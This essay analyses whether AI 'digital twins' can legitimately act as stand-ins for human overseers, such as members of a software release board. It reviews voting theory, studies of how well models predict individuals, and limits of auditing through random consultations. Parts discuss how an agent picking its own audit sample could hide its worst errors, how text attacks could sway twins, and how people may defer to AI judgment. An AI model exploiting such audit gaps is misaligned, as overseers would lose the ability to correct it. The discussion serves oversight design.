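Role-reversibility and answerability can both support the view that a person subject to a decision has a moral claim to have another human make it. *The right to human decision*, a paper on law and ethics, reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of this idea. These versions give human reviewers final authority over important algorithmic decisions, such as who gets a housing loan. But these endorsements don't show that anyone is morally entitled to a human decision.

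In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq examines whether such a right is justified, focusing on governments that use machine learning in areas such as welfare and bail. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he considers several possible justifications and finds each inadequate. He suggests that people should instead insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

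His doubts are strongest about the demand for answerability. When a tired judge refuses a defendant bail with one line of explanation, the defendant has received a human decision but few reasons. A machine that made fewer mistakes and gave her an explanation she could check and challenge would serve her better. Verfassungsblog similarly warns that trusting people merely because they are people can entrench bad practices and lead lawmakers to ignore improvements from well-designed automation.

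The two arguments for the right, from role-reversibility and from answerability, also conflict. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example of good human judgement is the criminal jury, which is very role-reversible but hardly answerable. Juries in countries such as England and the United States usually give no reasons for their verdicts, and the defendant can't cross-examine them afterwards. A professional judge who publishes long opinions is more answerable but much less likely than a juror to resemble the people she sentences. Anyone who relies on both arguments has to say which matters more in a given case.

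Huq's proposal is a weaker objection to role-reversibility, because Henderson and Brennan-Marquez already grant that machines might decide better. If they are right that citizens owe one another judgement by equals, a more accurate machine doesn't meet that obligation. But they need to explain why a defendant should accept a higher risk of wrongful conviction in order to be judged by equals. The defendant could reasonably prefer the machine, and it would be odd to force a human judge on him in the name of his own rights. Letting him waive the right would avoid this, although a society might still want human juries for its own reasons.

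Huq's doubts barely affect the argument from sovereignty, because it concerns who holds a power, not what the affected person is owed. Someone could agree with him that a bail applicant has no right to a human judge and still hold that a machine may decide bail only if a legislature of living people has given it that job. The legislature itself, not a prediction of what its members would choose, would also have to say what "better" means, for instance whether it matters more to jail fewer people who would have returned for trial or to release fewer who go on to commit crimes.

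## The view that living people may appoint a stand-in and withdraw it

On a middle view, living overseers may use their authority to appoint stand-ins. A model of an overseer, Ana, can exercise some of her authority if she appoints it, sets its *scope* (the decisions it may make), and can inspect, correct and dismiss it. Resembling her is not enough to give it authority. A legislature uses its authority in a similar way when it gives bail decisions to a machine, as does a shareholder when she signs a proxy form. The view's supporters accept the argument from sovereignty that a power has its effect only when its holder uses it, and add that appointing a stand-in is one way to use it.

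### Representatives for people without time to vote

Most of the detailed proposals come from research on voting. Voters, like a board with 200,000 patches a day to approve, are short of time. When Madrid asked its citizens to vote online on plans for one of its main squares, only 8% of eligible voters took part. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) cites this vote in arguing for "voting avatars", programs that follow debates and vote on each citizen's behalf.

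Grandi imagines a woman named Sylvia whose avatar has learned from her emails, her conversations and the votes she still casts herself every month. Each morning it sends her the day's political agenda, which she usually ignores. One evening she notices that it has suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars, because it relied on dubious sources she had viewed out of curiosity. She spends five minutes correcting it and finds that the discussion helps her work out her own position. Grandi leaves open how much autonomy an avatar should have and what legal status its decisions would have.

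Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would let owners decide how much freedom their bots get and when to step in. Lavi compares the bot to a hired lawyer rather than a political clone. A clone should vote as its owner would, mistakes included, while a lawyer should serve the owner's interests with expertise the owner lacks. An appointment therefore has to specify which role the stand-in will fill.

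*Augmented democracy*, an idea César Hidalgo introduced in 2018, would use software agents to let people participate in more decisions, and in finer detail. A voter in an ordinary election has to choose a bundle of policies. With a personal agent, she could support one party's tax policy and another's energy policy without studying every proposal herself.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing AI representatives with people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers usually vote those shares with little idea of what the investors want. Vanguard, a large fund company, ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible opted in. Under the proposal, an AI would learn each investor's preferences and predict their vote, and the fund would weight the predictions by the money invested. Investors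 would receive each decision with the reasons for it, and could correct what the AI had learned about them.

Under the proposal, the AI might eventually go beyond copying investors and predict how they would vote with more time and knowledge. Such a prediction is a modest version of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which Fulay and colleagues cite. An investor could reasonably let an AI copy their judgment but not try to improve on it, so agreeing to one shouldn't count as agreeing to the other.

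### Virtual democracy, step by step

*Virtual democracy* turns individual predictions into a group decision. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied it to dilemmas for self-driving cars, using answers that about 1.3 million people had given on a website. For the release board, a simple version would go like this:

1. **Collect choices.** The engineers show each member many pairs of imaginary releases and ask which of the two she prefers.
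2. **Fit a model of each member.** Suppose every option *x* has a benefit score *b(x)* and a risk score *r(x)*, and member *i* gives risk the weight *wᵢ*. Her score for the option, and the probability that she prefers *x* to *y*, are then

$$u_i(x)=b(x)-w_i\,r(x),\qquad P_i(x\succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i(x)-u_i(y))}}$$

   The program looks for the weight that makes her actual answers most probable.

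3. **Predict rankings.** When a real decision comes up, the program scores the new options and ranks them for each member.
4. **Apply a voting rule.** The *Borda count*, for example, gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each third.

Suppose the board can release a system to everyone (benefit 8, risk 5), release it only to selected hospitals (benefit 5, risk 2), or refuse (0 for both). If the members had voted themselves, their rankings would have been:

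| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Limited release | Full release | Refusal |
| Ben | Full release | Limited release | Refusal |
| Carla | Full release | Limited release | Refusal |
| Dev | Limited release | Full release | Refusal |
| Eva | Refusal | Limited release | Full release |

The limited release wins with seven points, against six for the full release and two for refusal.

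Now suppose Ana's true weight for risk is 1.1, but the program estimates it at 0.9. With the true weight, she scores the limited release at 2.8 and the full release at 2.5. With the estimated weight, the scores are 3.2 and 3.5, so the program reverses her first two choices. The full release now wins by seven points to six, so a small error about one member causes the system to be released to everyone.

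The program's own formula gives only a 57% chance that Ana prefers the full release, which was a warning that the prediction could be wrong. A sensible design would have the program ask her when a case is this close, and look for cases in which one uncertain ranking could change the winner.

The choice of voting rule affects how much such errors matter. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng and colleagues (2019) proved that the Borda count is robust to prediction errors, meaning that predicted and true preferences are likely to give the same winner. They also proved that a large family of rules based on majority comparisons between pairs of options lacks this robustness. Even under the Borda count, the two winners can still differ, and a board of five with a one-point margin has little protection against this.

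The rule can also change the winner even when every prediction is correct. Suppose three members rank the options full release, limited release, refusal, and two rank them limited release, refusal, full release. Full release has a majority of first choices, but limited release wins the Borda count by seven points to six. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives a similar example with seven voters. The members therefore need to choose the rule as well as their stand-ins, preferably before anyone knows which option would win under it.

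Virtual democracy doesn't by itself satisfy the middle view. Answering questions on a website about imaginary car accidents is very different from appointing a model to decide what real cars do. The board's engineers could likewise use the same procedure to build all five models from old minutes without asking anyone, and those models would have no mandate.

### What happened when researchers tried it

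*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests Hidalgo's idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on data from half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half.

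The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.68% of choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70.4%. Guessing would get about half right. The models were also compared with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always choose policies from the candidate on their side of politics. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's policies over one that wasn't in his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every language model at least 80%. The models could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the bundle rule can't do. But they were more accurate about liberals than about conservatives and centrists, and about people with a college education than about those without one. If agents like these voted, some groups would be represented less accurately than others.

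The models also helped estimate what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers poorly matched how often the full group chose each policy, with an R² of about 30%, where 100% would be a perfect match. Adding predicted choices for some of the other volunteers raised the R² to about 75%.

These results are encouraging for opinion research but are much weaker evidence about appointed representatives. The 76.68% measures how well a model can predict people's views from characteristics such as age, sex, education and political orientation, without having learned from any of their earlier choices. An agent that had learned from a person's own record might do better, and so might newer models, since those tested are several years old. Filling in choices for people who never answered is harmless in a poll, but in a binding vote it would give them representatives they never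 appointed.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a working public platform that comes closer to the middle view. An AI agent interviews each user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough to take part. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks possible consensus statements, all written by the participating agents. A voting rule then picks the winner. Users can edit the agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, or withdraw an opinion, and the platform then recalculates the result.

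By the time of the report, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more (an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

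Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's default answer on a topic may be replacing the agent's information about its user. This would be a serious fault on an oversight board, because five twins that all repeat the same model's answer would turn one opinion into five votes. But similar wording doesn't prove that the agents misrepresented anyone, since their users may really have agreed, and the interview group was small, with 33 opinions.

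Two language models acting as judges rated the platform's consensus statements above those from nine other methods for fitting the agents' opinions, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A statement that everyone can accept tends to be vague, and a release board has to decide whether to ship a product, which its members can't settle just by agreeing that safety is important.

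### Objections from democratic theory

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, grant that AI agents might represent people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. One of their objections is that such systems treat preferences as static. An agent trained on what Ana said in March may still vote on that basis in June, after she has changed her mind. They concede that consulting people over several rounds could solve this.

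They consider another loss more fundamental. People change their preferences by engaging with those who disagree, and Lazar and Manuali think this is valuable in its own right, in part because it helps a group reach compromises its members can live with. If Eva has to persuade Ana and Dev to refuse a release, she learns what they hope to gain from it, and they learn what she fears. If five twins vote instead, the members never have that conversation, and they understand one another no better than before, even if the twins predicted how it would have ended.

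Defenders can answer that most voters never have such conversations. Delegating routine votes could leave them more time to argue about important ones, and Sylvia's five minutes with her avatar did help her think. But her avatar works for her and won't have to live with the immigration policy. The defenders' reply is good enough for security patches, which the board would never have debated individually, but much weaker for a major release, where arguing about the case is a large part of the members' job.

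Lazar and Manuali also ask why the losers should accept the result. In a majority vote, anyone can see how the votes produced the outcome, but when a language model writes a consensus statement, nobody can reproduce the steps or rule out outside influence. Virtual democracy partly avoids this problem, because Eva can check a Borda count by hand. She can't check whether the program ranked Ana's preferences correctly. Only Ana can do that, so her duty to inspect her twin protects both of them.

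Revel and Pénigaud favour using AI to summarise what people think, to help them find common ground or reconsider their own views, but argue that the summaries should never bind anyone. This is partly because a group has no single will for a machine to find, as the voting examples show. A summary is one reasonable picture among several, and people must be free to reject it. They also think that consent requires rules everyone can understand, and that a language model can't answer for its choices as an official can.

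Finally, they worry that people would defer to a superintelligent system that shapes political decisions. They hold that legitimate authority depends on authorisation that people can withhold. They ask who would feel qualified to resist such a system's judgement, and conclude that the authorisation would in effect become unconditional.

This criticism is most convincing against a single system that tells everybody what they collectively want. Individually appointed agents are less vulnerable to it, because each person keeps one vote, an explicit rule can count the votes, and each appointment is conditional by design. Deference remains a worry, however, because Ana's power to dismiss her twin is of little use if she has come to believe that it always knows her mind better than she does.

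In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied *losers' consent*, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as fair. Their 181 participants voted on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage. An AI had first interviewed some of them for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some could explore a chart that placed other participants by their predicted support for the proposal, and could hear recordings about those participants' experiences. The predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time on average. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them.

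People who saw the chart trusted the decisions 0.71 standard deviations more and reported understanding them 0.77 standard deviations better. The effect on their willingness to comply was 0.34 standard deviations and statistically uncertain. The interview made people feel more heard, but on its own it had little effect on their trust. The chart raised trust less among people who had given an interview, perhaps because they felt more invested in the result.

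This is evidence that people accept defeat more readily when they can see who disagreed with them and why. It doesn't show that they would accept votes cast by stand-ins, because the participants voted for themselves. The researchers had also fixed every outcome in advance and chosen the profiles on the chart to match it. One participant who had not seen the chart correctly complained that the process was "rigged". The chart therefore increased trust in decisions that no real vote had produced. That trust counts as legitimacy in Weber's sense, but the chart gave nobody a reason to regard the decisions as binding. A company could use the same kind of chart to win acceptance for a badly predicted vote.

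### What a valid appointment requires

Suppose Ana wants her twin to vote on security patches while she is on leave. She can appoint it only if she is allowed to delegate her vote, which she isn't if the board's rules require members to vote in person. She also needs to know what she is appointing, including how often it has predicted her answers wrongly and on what kinds of questions. Finally, she must be free to refuse, because if the company makes the appointment a condition of keeping her seat, the company has effectively chosen the stand-in.

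The scope has to be clear enough for other people to apply, such as "patches to systems the board has already approved, until 1 June". "Anything I would be happy to leave to it" is too vague, because the twin's own prediction about Ana would then determine the limits of its authority. Predictions can safely narrow the scope, though. If the twin predicts that Ana would want to take back a decision, it should stop and ask her.

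Ana must be able to see how the twin voted and why, and to correct it. In Habermolt, correcting an agent's memory changes its future opinions but not those it has already given in other discussions. The user has to find and fix each one, so the more opinions an agent has given, the more work it takes to correct. A board would need a record of which votes relied on which belief about Ana, so that correcting a belief would bring all of those votes back to her.

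Ana should also be able to dismiss the twin immediately and without giving a reason, using a channel that the twin doesn't control. Dismissal ends the twin's authority over future decisions but doesn't remove software that a thousand hospitals have already installed. Hard-to-reverse decisions should therefore stay outside the twin's scope or wait until Ana has approved them herself.

The twin's independence matters as much as Ana's control. Fulay, Demir and colleagues are too optimistic in calling AI representatives "incorruptible". Gudiño-Rosero also studied attacks that use text to make a language model amplify or suppress particular opinions, and a file the twin reads could easily contain such text. Lobbyists who can read a model of Ana's preferences can also see exactly which argument to try. Lavi answers worries about secrecy partly by saying that people care less about political privacy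 than they once did, but the secret ballot also guards against vote selling and pressure from employers. Grandi lists vote buying among the problems that avatars would have to solve.

### A mandate nobody reviews any more

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may not have looked. The platform emails users every week about one of their agent's recent actions, choosing the one that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. However, the model compares the action with the agent's memory of the user, so if that memory is wrong, an opinion that repeats the mistake will appear accurate.

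Some of these appointments may therefore be revocable in theory but not in practice. Paine thought old laws keep their force if living people could repeal them and choose not to, but someone who has forgotten she has an agent isn't choosing to keep it. Jefferson's remedy of automatic expiry would suit this case better. The appointment could expire every six months unless Ana reviews a sample of the twin's votes, including some chosen at random, and renews it.

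Expiry has a drawback for people who would not have voted anyway. If only 2% of Vanguard's investors chose a policy, few would probably renew an AI representative twice a year. The others' votes would go back to fund managers, who know even less about what they want. For these investors, an AI representative that made a reasonable attempt to follow their wishes might be better, even if they neglected it, and a longer term would be defensible.

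A board member has no such excuse, because the company appointed her to examine releases. If Ana hasn't looked at her twin's votes for a year, she has stopped overseeing anything. The company should count her as absent, even if the twin has predicted every vote correctly.

### An appointment that binds people who did not make it

Ana's vote also affects other people. Suppose that she, Ben, Carla and Dev all appoint twins and Eva does not. Eva now attends a meeting with four programs that can outvote her on everything. Each of her colleagues can dismiss their own twin, but Eva can't dismiss any of the twins, and no other director is there for her to persuade. The patients whose hospitals run the software are in an even weaker position, since they appointed neither the twins nor the directors.

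It may sometimes be legitimate to appoint a stand-in whose decisions bind others. Every vote binds other people, and Eva has to accept even a careless one from Ben because the board's rules give him a vote. Those rules also determine whether she has to accept his twin's vote, and Ben can't change them by himself. Under an old legal maxim, someone with a delegated power may not delegate it again without permission. Whoever appointed Ben chose him for his judgement, so permission should come from them, and they could attach conditions, such as requiring at least three living members at every vote on a release.

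In a democracy, citizens themselves would have to give permission. A majority might allow voting agents over the objections of people who want everyone to vote in person. That decision could bind the minority, as other majority decisions do, as long as the minority had a fair chance to reverse it later. But if agents also voted on whether to keep the system, people who no longer paid attention to their agents would be helping to entrench it. Lavi accepts that the model would need separate procedures for different orders of legislation. The vote on whether stand-ins may continue voting should be among those reserved for living people.

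## How well models predict particular people, and how anyone would know

Before Ana appoints a twin, or renews its appointment, she needs to know how often it would get her decisions wrong. Published accuracy figures can mislead her because they measure different things. Some studies test whether a model can predict a group's average, such as the share of directors who would approve a release. Others test whether it can predict one person's answer to a survey question. The board needs a model that can predict one person's decision in a new, high-stakes case, and researchers have tested this ability least.

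Predicting a group's approval rate, predicting each member's decision and identifying objectors are different tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at another. Suppose 80 out of 100 directors would approve a release. A model that predicts approval for 80 of them chosen at random gets the approval rate exactly right, but on average it predicts only 68 of the 100 directors correctly. A model that predicts approval for all 100 is correct for 80 of them but identifies none of the 20 objectors.

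### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model what each person had told them and instructed it to answer as that person would.

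The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the simulations gave the right answer 85% of the time. It is a *normalised accuracy*, which, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, compares the model with the person's own consistency:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{how often the model gives the person's answer}}{\text{how often the person repeats it two weeks later}}$$

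The latest version of the study replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the raw figures. Given a person's interview and their answers to other survey questions, the model predicted their answers correctly 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 92%. But a program that gave everyone the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of about 75%. The interviews and survey answers clearly helped, but by much less than a reader might assume from the 92% figure alone.

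A model's accuracy can also exceed a person's own consistency. Suppose Ana answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy is about 110% (90/82), even though Ana could predict her own answers just as well by always guessing "yes".

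The economic games are closer to real decisions because participants' choices affected how much money they earned. Knowing more about a person didn't improve the predictions in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves without showing how they behave when something is at stake. For the same reason, a director's speeches about caution could be weak evidence of how she would vote.

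Three of the study's authors later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They disclose this and say that the study's design, data collection and first analyses came earlier.

### Five distortions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave digital twins a harder test. They started with a public dataset of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms, and asked each person's twin the same questions. Many of the questions were new, so they were less likely to be in the language model's training data.

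The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 0.833. Across the studies, the twins averaged 0.748. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Adding more than 500 answers about a person therefore brought the prediction closer by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Twins that knew only demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not significantly worse than the full twins.

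The full twins were better than the demographic twins at ranking people. If Ana is more worried about privacy than Ben, her twin's answers should show more worry than his twin's. The average correlation between people and their full twins was 0.20 across 164 outcomes, against 0.15 for the demographic twins. Peng and colleagues compare the 0.20 figure to the correlation between height and intelligence.

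They identify five distortions, and each would matter on a release board:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer on average to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Five such twins would probably disagree less often than five directors.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of the demographic twins, so a twin of Ana might largely be a model of women of her age and education.
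- **Unequal accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A director with an unusual background could have the least accurate twin, even if the company appointed her for that background.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted people more than their originals did, and were more accepting of technology. They were more comfortable with algorithmic hiring, for example. A lean towards technology is an especially bad fault in a system that decides whether to release AI products.
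- **Too much rationality.** Twins knew facts that their originals didn't, and chose the textbook answer more often. If Ana would misread a statistical table, her twin might read it correctly and vote differently, which would make it a worse model of her.

This study received wide coverage in September 2026. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* announced its publication in *Science Advances*, and *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), in Science News, described what appears to be the same study. The coverage shouldn't count as further evidence.

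Park and colleagues repeated some of these tests on their own participants, with more encouraging results. Their best simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64%, so they captured something individual. They also roughly halved most of the distortions that the researchers measured, but they were no less hyper-rational in the economic games.

A newer model may explain part of the difference between the two studies, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1. The questions probably matter too. Park's model had a person's answers to most of the General Social Survey when it predicted the rest, while Peng's twins had to extrapolate to unfamiliar subjects. A release board's routine cases may resemble the survey questions, but a case about a system with an ability no earlier system had is more like Peng's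 questions.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives a similar warning about predicting personality from what people write. In many of its tests, the models had a low average error because they predicted scores close to what is typical. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only a partial one.

### Knowing the group but not its members

A company might hope to consult fewer people by letting digital twins answer for the rest. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ask whether a smaller human sample with added twins can estimate something about people as precisely as the full human sample would. They call this *statistical substitutability*.

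Their method uses real answers to correct the twins' average error. The correction can remove a bias shared by all the twins, but it can't show which people differ from the average if the twins contain no information about that. If ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, after removing differences between the experimental conditions, then even with unlimited twins

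$$\text{reduction in variance}\le\rho^2$$

If a study has recruited only 90% of the people it needs, twins can make up for the missing 10% only if the correlation, ρ, is at least about 0.32 (ρ² ≥ 0.1). Wang and colleagues examined 12 experiments from the dataset behind Peng's twins. The median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26, so the twins couldn't have made up a 10% shortfall in any of the 12 studies at their actual size.

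One experiment tested whether the wording of a choice changes people's answers. Wording had a standardised effect of 0.76 on people and 0.94 on their twins. But the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no indication of who would answer above or below the average. A researcher who looked only at the averages might miss this and think the twins worked well.

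The twins in those experiments came from GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, so the researchers ran another test with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B. This test covered the mistaken beliefs American Democrats and Republicans hold about each other, which should have been easier to predict because a person's party is directly relevant. The newer models came closer to the group results. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.22, and no model reduced variance by more than 6.9%.

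For some purposes, only the group matters. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have understood or done, and Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether language models could help answer that question. He used the models to repeat three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. Each session started with no memory of the others, so he could assign thousands of sessions to different versions of a story, as a researcher assigns people in a randomised trial.

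The nearly 10,000 simulated decisions reproduced patterns in human judgment that differ from legal textbooks. In judging negligence, for instance, the models gave more weight to what people normally do than to costs and benefits, as human participants had. They also judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. Arbel found that the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. He proposes that judges consult the models as they would a dictionary, rather than let them decide cases. That limit is sensible because a verdict can depend on how much a factor matters, and an accurate picture of the public doesn't predict how a particular juror would vote.

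Predictions of group averages have continued to improve. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could predict the answers of groups of Europeans to new survey questions. On average, about 3% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. A company could learn something from such a model about how its customers feel about a product, but it couldn't use this result to claim that a particular customer would approve of the product.

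### Predicting people who hold office

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, studied people more like the members of a release board. They asked GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officers of particular public companies and predict how optimistic each would be about the American economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared its predictions with 6,075 real answers from 2002 to 2025. The individual answers had never been public, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

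The predictions matched the real answers reasonably well and improved when the model had more information, especially the executive's own earlier answers. Without those answers, the predictions for different executives varied only 26% as much as the real answers did, compared with 90% when the model had them. A twin of a director who has just joined the board might therefore be little more than a model of a typical director. Even for an experienced director, the study is only indirect evidence, because expressing pessimism in a survey is different from deciding to cancel something.

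*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. AI agents playing its members studied economic data, debated and voted. The best version correctly predicted 93.75% of the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024. The committee normally meets eight times a year, so this would be 15 correct predictions out of 16. The figure measures accuracy in predicting the committee's decisions, not each member's vote.

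Better evidence about individual votes comes from the US Supreme Court, although the method doesn't use a language model. *DRAssist* (2025) reports that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo predicted each justice's vote from past voting patterns and the other eight justices' votes in the same case. Their predictions were right 83% of the time, without using the content of the case. This method could help a board with one absent member, but it couldn't replace the whole board because it needs the other members' votes.

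None of the studies with language models tested whether a twin could predict a named person's decision in a grave and unfamiliar case. They also used different models, so an old result doesn't always show what the latest models can do:

| Study | What it tested | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Individual survey answers and game choices | GPT-4o in an earlier analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version |
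| Peng and colleagues | Individual answers to largely new questions | Mainly GPT-4.1; also GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Wang and colleagues | Group effects and individual differences | GPT-4.1-mini, then six models including GPT-5.4 |
| Graham and colleagues | Individual executives' expectations | Mainly GPT-5.4 |

Stronger models may well predict a person better, particularly with long records of that person's actual decisions. But a company still has to check a twin's predictions against the person's decisions, because it can't infer the twin's accuracy from the underlying model's general ability.

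### What a clean record proves

Christiano's random consultations provide such a comparison. Suppose a model would contradict the board in a fraction *p* of all cases. The chance that *n* random consultations reveal no disagreement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor can exclude an error rate with 95% confidence if a model with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

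The approximation works well once *n* is fairly large. If the board is consulted on 0.001% of decisions, Christiano's example rate, a million decisions produce about 10 consultations. If the board agrees with the model in all 10, the exact formula rules out only error rates above about 26%. The limit would be almost the same for Hou's simulated committee, which made one error in 16 meetings.

For the agent that installs 200,000 patches a day, the board would answer about two consultations daily. The table assumes that it never disagrees with the model:

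| Error rates excluded | Consultations needed | Decisions made meanwhile | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 26% | 10 | 1 million | 5 days |
| Above 1% | 299 | 30 million | 5 months |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 million | 4 years |
| Above 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 billion | 41 years |

An error rate of 1% would still mean 2,000 wrong decisions a day. If the board disagrees once, ruling out that rate takes 473 consultations instead of 299.

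The company could consult the board more often. At a rate of 0.1%, the board would see about 200 patches a day and could exclude a 1% error rate by the second day, but the members would have little time for each patch. More consultation doesn't solve the problem for major releases. With ten releases a year, the board would need about 30 years to reach 299, even if it decided every one itself.

Past decisions could provide some of the evidence, as long as the engineers didn't use them to build the model. But if a board has made only 12 rulings, testing the model on all of them would leave none to train it on, and even 12 correct predictions would exclude only error rates above about 22%.

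### Rare cases

An overall error rate can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the board would refuse one patch in 200. A program that approved every patch would be wrong only 0.5% of the time. It would have about a 22% chance of getting through 299 random consultations without a disagreement, and the auditors might then certify it as a stand-in.

Grave cases are even rarer. If one patch in 10,000 could shut down a hospital, the agent would handle about 20 such patches a day. With two random consultations a day, the board would see one of these roughly every 14 years and would need about 4,000 years to see 299.

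Sampling by stakes would make this much easier. The board could use one of its two daily consultations for a patch drawn at random from the 20 grave ones, and the other for a patch drawn at random from the rest. After 299 days without a disagreement, it could rule out an error rate above 1% in each group. Its workload would stay the same, although checking the ordinary patches would take twice as long. The even split also makes sense if a mistake on a grave patch does 10,000 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one, because each group then accounts for about half of the expected harm at equal error rates.

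To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the auditors have to weight each group by its size. The 20 grave patches are only 0.01% of the day's work, so counting both consultations equally would greatly exaggerate their share.

Somebody also has to decide which patches are grave. If the agent decides, its worst mistakes may be in the patches it wrongly considers harmless. A simple rule, such as one based on how many hospitals run the software, would be harder for the agent to influence. The board should still sample the ordinary patches, because some will be dangerous in ways the rule doesn't cover. As in Christiano's scheme, the agent must not be able to predict which patches will be drawn.

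Even this kind of sampling can't produce a track record for cases unlike any the board has seen. The model may have correctly predicted 299 of the board's decisions about hospital software, but that is little evidence of how well it would predict the board's decision on the first patch that lets an AI system change patients' treatment.

### When people change their minds

The calculations so far assume that the board would always give the same answer to the same case. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable people's moral choices are by repeatedly asking participants which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in sessions spread over up to two weeks. The study followed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case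 involved more trade-offs.

This complicates an audit, because some disagreements come from the person's own inconsistency. If Ana would change her answer on 10% of hard cases from one week to the next, a twin that perfectly reproduced last week's Ana would still disagree with her on 10% of them, and would almost certainly disagree at least once over 299 hard cases. The auditors would need to ask her about some cases twice to learn how much disagreement to expect, which takes more of her time. A majority vote of five members may be more stable than one member's answers, but not when the vote is close.

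Simple models trained on the participants' choices also became less accurate over time for people whose answers and apparent reasoning were unstable. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found that models trained on different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions. A twin of Ana may therefore make different predictions depending on which week the engineers interviewed her.

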